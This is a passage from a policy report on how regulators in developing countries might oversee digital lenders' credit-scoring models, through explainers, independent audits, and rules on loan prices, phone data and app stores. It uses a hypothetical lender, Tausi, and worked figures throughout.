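A regulator that obtains Tausi's model may still not understand it. The model could combine 260 features through thousands of branching rules, and no single rule would account for Achieng's 7%. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this situation as a game between a lender that builds a model and a regulator that sees only a simplified description of the model, called an explainer.

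The regulator moves first. It can limit the lender to a model simple enough to read in full, such as a weighted sum of five features, or it can allow a complex model and set conditions on the explainer. The lender then chooses the most accurate model the regulator permits.

To produce the explainer, someone takes the scores that the complex model gives to a large number of people and finds the weighted sum of five features that comes closest to reproducing them. The regulator sees only those weights. It decides what they ought to be, and the lender may use any model whose explainer matches. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender's best response is to obey on the five features and leave everything else alone:

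final score = (five features × the regulator's weights) + (the part of the lender's preferred score that the five features do not explain)

The regulator therefore controls what it can see and nothing more, which makes the choice of the five features crucial. A small example shows why. Suppose Tausi scores people out of 100, using only two features:

score = 90 − 10 × (balance often near zero) − 8 × (cheap phone)

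Half of all applicants have a balance that is often near zero, and the share is the same for women and men. Among women, 45% have a cheap phone, compared with 15% of men, so 30% of all applicants have one if the two groups are the same size. The average woman therefore scores 8 × (0.45 − 0.15) = 2.4 points less than the average man, entirely because of the difference in phones.

Suppose the regulator can look at only one feature. A general explainer uses the feature that accounts for most of the variation in scores. That is the balance, which contributes 10² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 to the variance, while the phone contributes 8² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 13.4. The balance and its weight look sensible to the regulator, and the gap of 2.4 points remains. A targeted explainer uses the feature that best predicts whether an applicant is a woman. That is the phone, and the regulator can order Tausi to reduce the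 phone's weight.

Blattner and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When the regulator's worry is a gap between groups, the best explainer uses the features that best predict group membership, even if they say little about repayment. They also show when a complex model with an explainer serves the regulator better than a simple model:

error in describing the difference between the lender's ideal score and the regulator's < error in describing the regulator's ideal score

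Each description may use only a handful of features. The complex model is the better choice if the disagreement between lender and regulator is easier to summarise than credit risk. In the Tausi example, one feature captures the whole disagreement. If hundreds of features each contributed a little to the disagreement, a short explainer would miss most of it, and the regulator might be better off insisting on a simple model.

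### The test on US credit data

Blattner and colleagues then applied the theory to about 300,000 people in the files of a US credit bureau who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the sample to predict whether each person would default within 24 months, using 518 variables, and tested them on the rest. About a fifth of the sample belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. The models did not have this information, but the simulated regulator used it to choose its explainers. The regulator's objective rewarded accurate scores and penalized any gap between the average scores of minority and non-minority borrowers.

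The researchers assumed that a lender would approve anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. In the table, a positive gap means the non-minority group did better.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
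| Complex model, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-feature model, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five-feature model, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explainer closed the approval gap almost entirely and predicted repayment better than either simple model. Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that a simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but their results show that it reduces the gap to 1.0 point. Simple models therefore reduced the gap a good deal, and their main drawback was lower accuracy.

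The general explainer identified records of missed payments and debts in collection, which predict default. The targeted explainer added people's average credit card limit and a measure of their card use over the past eight months, which reflect access to credit as well as risk. An official who made the natural request for a lender's five most important variables would have received something close to the general list, without the features that mattered most for the gap.

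Approval rates also make the targeted explainer look better than it is. The average minority applicant still scored 4 points lower, and the approval gap vanished only at the assumed cut-off of 85%. If a lender uses the score to set prices or credit limits, as Tausi does for limits, the remaining difference in scores would affect the terms its customers get.

Under the targeted explainer, the complex model had an error of 0.1031, the same as a model that uses only an off-the-shelf commercial credit score. The constraint therefore eliminated all the accuracy the lender had gained from 518 variables and machine learning. The five-feature models did worse than the commercial score.

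Much of the extra error in simple models may come from limiting them to five features. A plain linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the complex model. Reading 518 weights is tedious, but each one has a fixed meaning, and an analyst can sort them in a spreadsheet. Blattner and colleagues report that complex models with explainers also did better when the limit was ten or twenty features, but a regulator could still consider limits between twenty and 518.

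In a second exercise, the regulator cared about losses in a recession, the traditional concern of a bank supervisor. The choice of explainer hardly mattered there. In the bad economy, the unconstrained model had an error of 0.178, and using either the general or the targeted explainer reduced it to about 0.156. The exercise crudely assumes that a group of recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. Still, it suggests that the ordinary explainers lenders already offer may be adequate for questions about a lender's safety, but that relying on them to look for discrimination is dangerous.

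### Where the assumptions fail

The proofs assume a regulator that knows as much as the lender about how features relate to repayment. This is at least conceivable in the United States, because every lender can buy the same bureau file and a regulator could obtain it too. But Tausi built its 260 features from text messages on its customers' phones. Another lender will have defined its own differently, and a regulator without the underlying data cannot work out what any of the weights should be.

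The targeted explainer also requires knowing which group each borrower belongs to. Blattner and colleagues inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, using Florida voter registrations and US census data, and their sample was designed to include enough minority borrowers. A Kenyan regulator interested in ethnicity, or an Indian one interested in caste, would need comparable records. Without them, the regulator could not choose the five features and would have to use the general explainer or guess.

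Everyone in the main sample had already obtained a credit card, so the 4.5-point gap applies to people a lender had accepted. FinRegLab reports that about a quarter of US adults have little or no credit history, and many of them would not have appeared in such a sample. Such people are the main market in the countries where Tausi and its competitors work, so the US percentages can't be used to forecast results for them. The reasoning about which features to inspect carries over better because it doesn't depend on American data.

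Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator who cares more than the lender about some kinds of applicant, such as rural ones, need not constrain a complex model at all, because a model that is right about every kind of applicant serves both. But the proof ignores the difficulty of learning from a limited sample. If only 300 of a lender's 50,000 borrowers are rural, its model may be wrong about rural people, and an explainer will describe the model without revealing the mistake.

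The game also leaves out dishonesty, since its regulator receives a correct description of the model the lender uses. Tausi could describe one model and run another, or retrain in June and send the April weights. Blattner and colleagues cite earlier research showing that simple explanations can miss important differences in how models behave. A regulator would at least need to submit test applications to the live system and compare the answers with the explainer.

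These failures weaken the case against simple models where supervisory capacity is low. The comparison that favours complex models assumes the regulator can calculate the right weights and verify them. A regulator that can do neither is choosing between the first and fourth rows of the table. The simulated lender produced a gap of 4.5 points with an unrestricted complex model, and 1.8 points when it could use only five features of its own choosing. An official with no statistical training can enforce a limit on the number of features by counting them. The limit makes forecasts worse, so the lender refuses some people who would have repaid and lends to some who won't. This effect could be large for thin-file borrowers, but nobody has measured it on mobile-money data as Blattner and colleagues did on bureau data. A short list of features can also still include the borrower's phone model.

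A regulator with one or two analysts could ask each lender which five features are most closely associated with gender among customers whose gender it knows, how much weight each feature has in the model, and how approvals and defaults change when the lender removes them. The lenders would do the calculations, and the analysts would compare the answers across lenders and focus on the unusual ones.

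Blattner and colleagues also discuss punishing lenders after the fact for bad results, such as unequal approvals or excessive defaults. They say that the evidence arrives late and that a regulator can't easily tell a bad model from bad luck. The delay is much less serious for Tausi's 30-day loans, whose outcomes are known within weeks, than for the credit cards in the paper's data, where a US regulator would have waited two years. Bad luck remains a problem, since a drought can push up defaults at every lender in a region, but a regulator with loan-level records from all of them could see that defaults had risen everywhere at once.

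## The case for independent auditors

A regulator can require an audit that it couldn't carry out itself. Securities regulators make companies hire accountants and act on what the accountants report, but rarely check the accounts line by line themselves. A central bank with no data scientists could likewise make an outside audit a condition of a digital lender's licence. India's June 2026 draft on model risk is a step in this direction, since it would let the supervisor send external experts to inspect models that lenders buy.

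One auditor can also serve many countries. Lenders in Nairobi and Lusaka score people on similar mobile-money records, so the tests for one lender should need only modest changes for the next. As a hypothetical example, if an auditor spent $200,000 developing tests and templates and then $10,000 on each lender, one audit would cost $210,000, but twenty would cost $20,000 each. A precedent in medicine is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, under which one audit of a manufacturer serves regulators in several countries. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 existing audit systems, including this one.

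Outsiders sometimes find problems that official testers miss. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software for years without comparing demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it did not notice until 2019 that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. An outside study, Gender Shades, had drawn attention to the problem.

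### How rare audits are

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of working AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Ten to fifteen met the strictest definition. By comparison, Latin American governments alone have 234 documented algorithms. The paper found no fully published audits in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, and the three academic audits it found in South Asia all tested commercial face or speech recognition in India. The Eticas Foundation, the non-profit arm of an algorithm-auditing firm, published the paper in July 2026.

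None of the systems they describe scores borrowers. They also leave out work by Women's World Banking and the University of Zurich at Banco Anonimo and Lendingkart, which might count under a looser definition. The true total is therefore probably a little higher, but audits would still be very rare.

Lack of access explains part of the shortage. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match welfare records. It could not get access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead.

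### Four patterns, mostly from one audit

Galdon Clavell and Magaard report four patterns in the systems they examined. In their summary of the evidence, they link all four to one audit, which Eticas carried out in 2019 and 2020 on a national child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children, and local offices received monthly lists of those it rated most at risk. The last column of the table applies each pattern to Tausi Credit.

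| Pattern | What Eticas found | What it might look like at Tausi |
|---|---|---|
| A target chosen because it is easy to predict | Developers tried five targets and picked entry into a programme that separates children from their families. Many mistreated children never enter one | Tausi predicts repayment within 30 days, which is easy to record, even if the borrower repaid with another loan |
| A headline accuracy figure that hides errors | The AUC was 0.94, but the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated | Tausi advertises its Gini and never reports errors at its cut-off |
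| Scores for people missing from the training data | Developers left out children aged 16 and 17 and those without parental records, but the system scored them anyway | Tausi trains on busy M-Pesa users, then scores people with a handful of texts |
| Bias that survives the removal of a sensitive attribute | Indigenous children received higher risk scores, although the model had no data on indigenous status | Women score lower because more of them have cheap phones |

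Lenders also quote the AUC, the accuracy measure reported for this model, so its limits matter for credit audits. About 3 children in every 1,000 experienced the separation that the model predicted, and the system flagged the 5% with the highest scores. Among 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000 and catch 73% of the roughly 300 who were separated, or 219. It would miss 81, and more than 95% of its alerts would concern children who were not later separated from their families. Because separation is so rare, even a good ranking produces mostly false alarms. Rarity doesn't change the AUC itself, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the AUC as inflated by it. Defaults are far more common than family separations, so the effect is weaker in lending, but an auditor should still ask for errors at the cut-off as well as the AUC.

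Removing indigenous status from the model also made the disparity harder to monitor. Eticas recommended that the government record indigenous status for evaluation only. Lenders that leave gender out of their models create the same problem.

An audit can work with modest data. For the Inter-American Development Bank, Eticas examined Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospitals when a patient may deteriorate, using 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's alerts were correct for 67.9% of the men and 39.3% of the women. The bank published the report in full. Eticas also carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia with GIZ, the German development agency, and in every system it found problems that the developers could fix.

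These cases show that audits find faults when someone arranges them. The four patterns are a good checklist for a credit audit, but they come from one child-welfare system, so we can't infer from them how often credit models have the same faults.

### Should funders require audits?

Each of these engagements happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a United Nations programme chose to pay for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits are scarce because of a lack of funding, since auditors will acquire the skills once someone pays for the work. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is between $350 million and $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets conditions for its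 lending, doesn't mention AI.

They ask funders for five commitments. Funders should make independent evaluation a condition of their money and include its cost in the project budget, with closer scrutiny for systems that have more power over people. Evaluators should study effects on people as well as the model itself. Funders should also build these checks into their existing vetting and evaluation, settle publication by contract before anyone knows the findings, and pay for open tools that don't depend on one vendor.

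The paper's best precedent comes from medicine. In 2005, medical journal editors refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main US database tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting positive results fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may explain part of that fall, but the rise in registrations shows how quickly people comply when someone they depend on sets a condition.

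A development bank that had lent money to Tausi could easily add such a clause, but it wouldn't cover the many African scoring firms that have raised no outside funding. Paying for an audit also doesn't guarantee its publication. In the child-welfare case, the system's funder prompted the audit and Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report.

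Eticas's commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, so both would benefit if funders took the paper's advice. The paper discloses both facts. It also describes the audits as inexpensive without giving a price, and it calls state capacity "the binding constraint" in one section but attributes the problem to funding everywhere else. The dispute over whether regulators mainly lack skill, money or power extends well beyond Eticas.

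The teams in the thirteen assessments willingly handed over code and data, but those that fixed every problem gained no certificate and no easier access to funding. Whoever pays for the audits, a regulator could at little cost reward such fixes, for example by renewing an audited lender's licence faster.

### The proposals of 2022

In 2022, Raji and colleagues set out how a system of independent audits might work in the United States. They compared audits of products and services from organic food to nursing homes, and concluded that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and keeps the results to itself. Their evidence includes an experiment in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them.

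One proposal for independent audits starts with a national system for reporting harm, so auditors know where to look first. A public board would accredit auditors and set rules on independence. Companies would have to give auditors access to their systems, but could do so without handing over the model. In its face recognition tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has companies run their models through an interface, and an auditor could test a lender's model the same way. Summaries of the results would go into a register, and auditors would return to check whether anything had changed.

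Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people involved in auditing algorithms, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. They too recommended mandatory audits, disclosure of the main findings and reports of harm. Their survey explains why good intentions are not enough:

| What auditors reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a standard framework and set of tools | 7% |
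| Had no commitment from the company to fix problems by a set date | 65% |
| Had recommended changes that the company did not make | 80% |
| Lacked necessary data or technical access, second-party auditors | 58% |
| Lacked necessary data or technical access, third-party auditors | 50% |

The two papers differ on accreditation, although Raji worked on both. *Outsider Oversight* recommends it, while the people surveyed for the other paper ranked it among their three lowest priorities out of 13. Most of them worked in the United States or Europe, with only one respondent each in Africa, Asia and South America. Accreditation probably matters more in Lusaka than in Washington, because regulators without the experience to judge an auditor's work directly have little except the auditor's credentials to go on.

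Complaints may be the most useful part of the plan for a regulator with few staff, because a clerk can count them by lender. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. They also cite a study in which residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain about street conditions, so a lender may receive few complaints because its customers are less likely to complain.

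Others worry about who will shape the new profession. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by established accounting firms, standards bodies and venture capital, which will influence what an audit means in practice. Most of these firms are in rich countries. A British government study counted 524 suppliers of AI assurance in the UK in 2024. Without work for local auditors, regulators in poorer countries would be using tests designed abroad.

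### What existing rules make auditors check

Pakistan already makes outside firms audit loan apps. Its Securities and Exchange Commission (SECP), which licenses non-bank lenders, introduced the rule in a 2022 circular. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that a lender must get SECP's approval before launching an app and submit a certificate from a cybersecurity firm approved by the telecommunications regulator. According to SECP (2023), the certificate confirms that the app doesn't access customers' personal data. In an account of talks with the telecommunications regulator a few months later, SECP said the auditors certify the confidentiality and security of apps.

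None of this covers the scoring model. An app could presumably be certified even if its model rejected every woman who applied. The rule may still limit the data the model can learn from, since SECP (2024) requires lenders to prevent unauthorised access to borrowers' phone books and photo galleries.

Pakistan's method of enforcement is more promising than the content of its audits. SECP publishes a whitelist of approved apps, and since May 2023 Google has checked the list before admitting a Pakistani loan app to its store. PhoneWorld's *25 SECP-Approved Loan Apps Operating in Pakistan* counted 25 apps on one version, and ProPakistani's *SECP Shares New Whitelist of Approved Lending Apps* (2025) shows that SECP was still updating the list in December 2025. An authority with few inspectors can therefore keep an app off most Android phones by not listing it. If SECP added a test of the credit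 model to the certificate, the same mechanism would enforce it. However, its recent changes have mostly made it easier to enter the market. In 2024 it introduced a self-assessment form to speed up applications, and in November 2025 it relaxed the experience requirements for founders and chief executives of lending companies (SECP, 2025).

India came closer to auditing the model but put off doing so. In November 2021 a Reserve Bank working group proposed that a new agency verify lending apps (SCC Online, *RBI releases Report of Working Group on digital lending*, 2021). The group also wanted lenders to train scoring algorithms on accurate and diverse data, and to make them auditable for minimum underwriting standards and signs of discrimination. The Reserve Bank put some of the group's proposals into effect at once and accepted others only in principle, pending further study (*Recommendations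 of the Working group on Digital Lending*, 2022). According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2022), the recommendation on algorithms was among those accepted in principle.

The Reserve Bank's *Digital Lending Directions, 2025* (2025) include neither the verification agency nor the algorithm audit. A lender's own compliance officer certifies that its apps follow the rules on disclosure, complaints and data. The Reserve Bank then publishes the list of apps automatically and "shall not verify/ validate" it. The Directions require lenders to record at least each borrower's age, occupation and income, but not gender, and to keep the information for audit, which would help an auditor compare similar applicants.

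New York City has gone further, though for hiring software. Its law requires an annual bias audit based on impact ratios, the same kind of measure as the disparate-impact ratio in lending. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers the law covers published an audit.

| Rule | Who checks | What the check covers | Does it test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, loan apps | An approved cybersecurity firm | App security and access to personal data | No |
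| India, loan apps | The lender's compliance officer | Disclosure, complaints and data collection | No |
| New York City, hiring software | An outside auditor | Selection rates by group, once a year | Yes, but only overall results |

### An audit of one lender, in order

Suppose Kenya's central bank orders an audit of Tausi after a run of complaints. The bank chooses the auditor and funds the audit through a levy on all licensed lenders. If the bank audited 25 of Kenya's 252 licensed lenders a year at a hypothetical price of KSh 5 million each, an equal levy would cost each lender about KSh 500,000. A levy based on loan volume would cost the smallest lenders less.

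The work begins with defining the scope. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to test for a breach of a particular rule rather than for bias in general. The contract might therefore require the auditor to check, for Tausi's 30-day loan over the past 12 months, whether women were approved as often as men with similar repayment records, and how many customers paid fees of more than half the amount they borrowed. Before the audit produces any findings, the contract should also settle who may publish them.

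Next comes the data request. The auditor asks for Tausi's application and loan records, the documents that describe its model and past settings, and the complaints. Customers' text messages can stay on Tausi's servers. The number of applications needed depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, is:

applicants needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

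Here p is the approval rate and d is the gap. At an approval rate of about 50%, detecting the 18-point gap in the earlier example would take about 125 women and 125 men. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 4,400 of each, and a 1-point gap 40,000 of each. A large digital lender would have that many applicants, but a small one might not, and its auditor could only rule out large gaps.

The auditor has to test the data before testing the model. It compares the loan records with Tausi's mobile-money statements to see whether any loans are missing. Then it runs 500 past applications through the model and compares the results with the scores that Tausi recorded at the time. If they don't match, Tausi has supplied a different model or different data. After these checks, the auditor examines the label, errors at the cut-off, applicants unlike those in the training data, and gaps between groups.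 It should also phone a sample of borrowers, because Tausi's records won't show their debts to other apps. Auditors often skip this step. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, only 41% of respondents thought it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm.

The central bank gets the full report, and the public gets a summary. It lists anything that Tausi refused to provide. Tausi can reply in writing but can't edit the findings. Without a public summary, a company could restrict who reads its audit, as the hiring-software company HireVue did by making people sign a confidentiality agreement first. A regulator worried that publication would make companies less open could borrow from US accounting law, under which the body that inspects audit firms doesn't publish defects that a firm fixes within 12 months.

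The remedy for each finding needs a specific change, a deadline and a number to show whether it worked. By 1 June, Tausi might have to stop scoring applicants on their phone model, and three months later report approval rates for women and men. The survey figures suggest that Tausi might ignore a recommendation, so the central bank would need to be able to restrict its licence or, as in Pakistan, get its app removed from Google's store.

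Tausi keeps retraining its model, so an audit of the March version is weak evidence about the September version. The auditor should repeat the main tests after each major change, which will cost much less once the scripts are written. Repeated audits of Facebook showed that it was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing adverts after saying it would stop.

Almost no audit costs have been published. The auditors in the 2022 survey ranked cost as one of their two biggest barriers, but neither that paper nor Galdon Clavell and Magaard gives a price for an audit. The nearest figure, cited by Raji and colleagues, is the $2.2 million that listed US companies spend on average to comply with the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That figure covers the accounts of whole companies, so it gives little idea of what a small lender would pay for an audit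 of its credit model.

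## The case for regulating the loan instead of the model

Suppose an auditor finds that Tausi Credit approves women and men at the same rate, and the central bank renews its licence. Achieng and hundreds of other customers of both sexes have each rolled their loans over five times. The audit is accurate, but it shows only that women and men are equally likely to get a harmful loan. Some people would therefore leave the 260 features in Tausi's model alone and limit what the company may charge, what it may read on a phone and how it may collect its debts.

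The practical argument for regulating the loan is that a clerk can check limits on fees and app permissions. A fee of KSh 450 on a KSh 3,000 loan for 30 days comes to 0.5% a day, which the clerk can compare with a legal maximum. Android lists the permissions an app requests. The limits also still apply no matter how often Tausi retrains its model.

A price cap also affects which borrowers the lender accepts. A higher fee lets Tausi profit from riskier applicants, so lowering the maximum fee makes it less profitable to lend to people who will probably fail to repay. A regulator can do this without seeing the model's scores.

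Regulators often set rules for the loan instead of the model. Agusman, who supervises online lenders at Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK), defended limits on loan prices as consumer protection (OJK, 2025). Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission wrote its lending rules in response to complaints about exploitation, privacy violations and harassment, according to its *Digital Lending* (2025). Civil society groups have pressed for similar limits. The Jakarta Legal Aid Institute backed 19 citizens who sued the Indonesian state over its weak control of online lending, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2024.

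Scholars tend to want both kinds of rule. Nikita Aggarwal of the Oxford Internet Institute, writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine Finance & Development (2021), argued that people can't protect their privacy by clicking "I agree", because lenders know and control so much more than borrowers do. Aggarwal would ban social media data from credit decisions and make lenders prove that other alternative data improve accuracy enough to justify collecting them, but also wants lenders to keep validating their models. Lainez and Gardner go further and propose a legal framework for the scoring itself, although they consider Vietnam's regulator poorly equipped to deal with algorithmic scoring.

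### What four countries cap or ban

| | India | Nigeria | Indonesia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No cap, but lenders must disclose the annual rate | No cap, but the regulator monitors rates | 0.3% a day on consumer loans of up to six months | 6% a month in interest, with a higher limit for interest and fees together |
| Total charges | No limit | No limit | No more than the amount borrowed | No more than the amount borrowed |
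| Further borrowing | No automatic increase in credit limits | No automatic lending | Debt limited to 30% of income, in stages | No separate limit |
| Phone data | No access to contacts, call logs or files | No access to contacts, call logs or photos | Camera, microphone and location only | No use of contact lists to collect debts |
| Who checks | The lender's own compliance officer | FCCPC | OJK | Securities and Exchange Commission |

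India regulates how a loan works more than its price. Under the RBI's 2025 Directions, the money must go straight into the borrower's bank account and repayments straight to the lender, so an app company can't deduct a charge along the way. A lender must tell a defaulter which collection agent it has appointed before the agent makes contact. In November 2025, the *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities) Directions* (2025) repeated these requirements for non-bank lenders. If an app company guarantees a lender against defaults, the guarantee may cover no more than 5% of the money lent. The licensed lender therefore bears most of the losses from a bad scoring model and has a reason to care how good the model is.

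Indian borrowers also get a cooling-off period of at least one day, when they can return the loan and pay interest only for the time they had it. If Achieng returned her loan after a day, she would owe the KSh 3,000 plus one-thirtieth of the fee, or KSh 15. But the lender may keep a "reasonable" one-time processing fee. If Tausi called KSh 300 of its fee a processing charge, returning the loan would cost her KSh 305. According to Mondaq's *RBI Digital Lending Directions 2025*, borrowers previously had three days to return any loan longer than a week.

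A clerk would struggle to apply Nigeria's rule on interest rates. The FCCPC's *Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations, 2025* (2025) require the commission to monitor rates and ensure they are not "exploitative and inimical to consumer interest", but give no number. Other provisions are easier to check. A lender may register no more than five apps, and must confirm on its application form that they will not read contacts, call logs or photos. It may lend only to people who ask. It must answer complaints within 48 hours and produce its records within 48 hours of a demand. Companies can be fined up to ₦100 million or 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is greater.

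Twice a year, each Nigerian lender must report how many loans it made, their total value, the interest and fees it collected and the complaints it received. A clerk could divide the interest and fees by the value lent and see that one lender collects 15% and another 40%. But the required items don't include the length of the loans, so the clerk can't tell whether the second lender is expensive or lends for longer. They don't include rollovers either. Lenders could report both at almost no cost, since they have to record them to run their business.

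In January 2022, the Philippine central bank's ceilings took effect, limiting interest and fees to a combined 15% a month on loans of up to 10,000 pesos lasting no more than four months. Tausi charges exactly 15%. Since 2019, the country's Securities and Exchange Commission has also treated contacting people in a borrower's phone book as unfair collection unless they guaranteed the loan. In November 2021, it stopped registering new lending apps.

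A limit on total charges, as in Indonesia and the Philippines, prevents the worst outcomes but takes effect late. A limit equal to the amount borrowed would stop Achieng's charges only during her seventh rollover. A limit of one rollover would protect her much sooner, but neither India's digital lending rules nor Nigeria's regulations contain one. Even with a rollover limit, Tausi could ask her to repay the loan and immediately take out a new one, so the clerk would need loan-level records to count new loans made within a day or two of an old one closing.

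Indonesia's limit on debt is hard to check when borrowers can't document their income. VOI's *OJK to Apply a 30 Percent Loan Debt Ratio Limit in 2026* reports that OJK is phasing in a maximum of 30% of a borrower's income. A salaried worker can show a payslip, but a vegetable seller like Achieng can't, so Tausi would estimate her income from her text messages. If she earned KSh 10,000 a month, her limit would be KSh 3,000. But if Tausi's parser counted her brother's KSh 2,000 for the funeral as income, the limit would rise to KSh 3,600, and a loan costing KSh 3,270 to repay would become legal. Enforcing the limit therefore requires someone to check how lenders estimate income.

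### The rules in court

Lenders can delay simple rules by challenging the legal authority behind them. Nigeria's regulations took effect in July 2025, but a Lagos court suspended them on 15 April 2026 in a case brought by an association of firms that provide services over mobile networks. The commission had approved no loan apps since the order, and it denied a story that it had approved 48, according to Fabunmi (2026), *FCCPC denies expanding Nigeria's licensed loan App list*. The court upheld the regulations and lifted the suspension on 20 July, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The association appealed within days and sought another order to stop enforcement, according to The Sun Nigeria's *DEON battle shifts to A'Court as WASPAN moves to stop FCCPC enforcement* (2026).

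Indonesia's price cap led to an antitrust case. The lenders' association first set a maximum rate in its code of conduct. The competition authority, KPPU, treated the limit as an illegal price-fixing agreement (Nugraha, 2026, *Aspek Perlindungan Konsumen Harus Jadi Prioritas dalam Penyelesaian Masalah Pindar-KPPU*) and fined 97 lenders a total of Rp 755 billion. Much of the argument concerned a spoken order from OJK to the industry. Expert opinion held that such an order was valid if OJK had the authority and followed the right procedure (Hutauruk, 2026, *Batas Wewenang OJK dan KPPU Jadi Sorotan dalam Kasus Bunga Pindar*).

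A Jakarta court annulled the fines, reasoning that firms can't be punished for following their supervisor's directions (Saputra, *Pengadilan Batalkan Putusan KPPU, Denda Rp 755 Miliar ke 97 Fintech Pinjol*, October 2026). The legal process was still running in mid-November (Saputra, *Pengadilan Niaga Batalkan Putusan KPPU Soal Suku Bunga Pinjol, Begini Respons OJK*, 2026). OJK could have avoided much of this by putting the cap in a written regulation from the start, as it did later. Any regulator that lets an industry association set the cap runs the same risk.

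These cases weaken the claim that loan rules need little supervisory capacity. The rules need few data scientists, but they need a clear legal mandate and lawyers who can defend it. An order to open a scoring model to inspection would also need both, and would probably meet at least as much resistance.

### App stores as gatekeepers

Most digital borrowers reach a lender through an app, and on Android phones most apps come from Google's store. Google can therefore enforce a country's rules on lenders that its regulator can't find. In several countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, it asks developers of loan apps for proof that they are licensed or work with a licensed lender. Since May 2023 its policy has barred loan apps everywhere from reading contacts and photos. The policy also generally forbids loans that fall due in full within 60 days, so Tausi's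 30-day loan would need one of the exceptions Google allows where local law permits such lending.

The ban on reading contacts matters mainly for debt collection. Collectors have used borrowers' phone books to call relatives and employers, and a lender that never receives the phone book can't do this. Google can enforce the ban by examining the app, whereas a ban on harassment depends on frightened borrowers coming forward.

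A ban on collecting data also changes the scoring model, since the model can't use data that the lender doesn't collect. But the current bans don't clearly cover text messages, the data that matters most to Tausi. Text messages aren't on Google's list for loan apps or Nigeria's application form, and India's rule covers "telephony functions" without specifying whether they include texts. Banning lenders from collecting text messages as well would protect Achieng's privacy but remove most of the data that let Tausi lend to her. The Rwandan study found that airtime top-ups alone predict about as well as more intrusive data, so the loss might be small, but one study isn't enough to justify a ban.

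The evidence on how well app stores do this job is largely counts of removed apps. The Indian government told parliament that Google removed more than 2,500 loan apps from its store between April 2021 and July 2022, and more than 2,200 between September 2022 and August 2023. That is about 156 a month, then 183. Google can clearly remove apps in bulk, but the rate didn't fall, either because developers kept returning under new names or because Google was getting better at finding them. The counts don't show whether fewer people borrowed from illegal lenders.

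Google also depends on the regulator's list. Pakistan's whitelist works because its regulator approves each app. India's public directory is a weaker guide because the central bank doesn't verify it. The directory went online in 2025, as RBI (2025) had announced. Nigeria has replaced case-by-case app removals with fixed penalties, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Tightens Digital Lending Rules With Heavy Penalties*. The change makes sense because a lender whose app is removed can still offer it as a file that borrowers install from a website. Nigeria's form includes a question about whether lenders distribute apps this way, but an illegal lender won't fill in the form.

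### What a price cap does to lending

The main objection to price caps is that lenders respond by refusing the riskiest applicants. Tausi's figures show how. It breaks even when the probability of default equals:

(fee − 150) ÷ (fee + 3,000)

Indonesia's caps on consumer loans can be used in this formula. In 2023 OJK planned to lower the maximum from 0.3% a day to 0.2% in 2025 and 0.1% in 2026, according to VOI's *OJK Will Lower Pinjol Flowers, This Is The Amount*.

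| Price limit | Highest fee on KSh 3,000 for 30 days | Highest default probability at which Tausi breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tausi's current fee) | KSh 450 | 8.7% |
| 0.3% a day | KSh 270 | 3.7% |
| 0.2% a day | KSh 180 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% a day | KSh 90 | None, since the fee doesn't cover the KSh 150 running cost |

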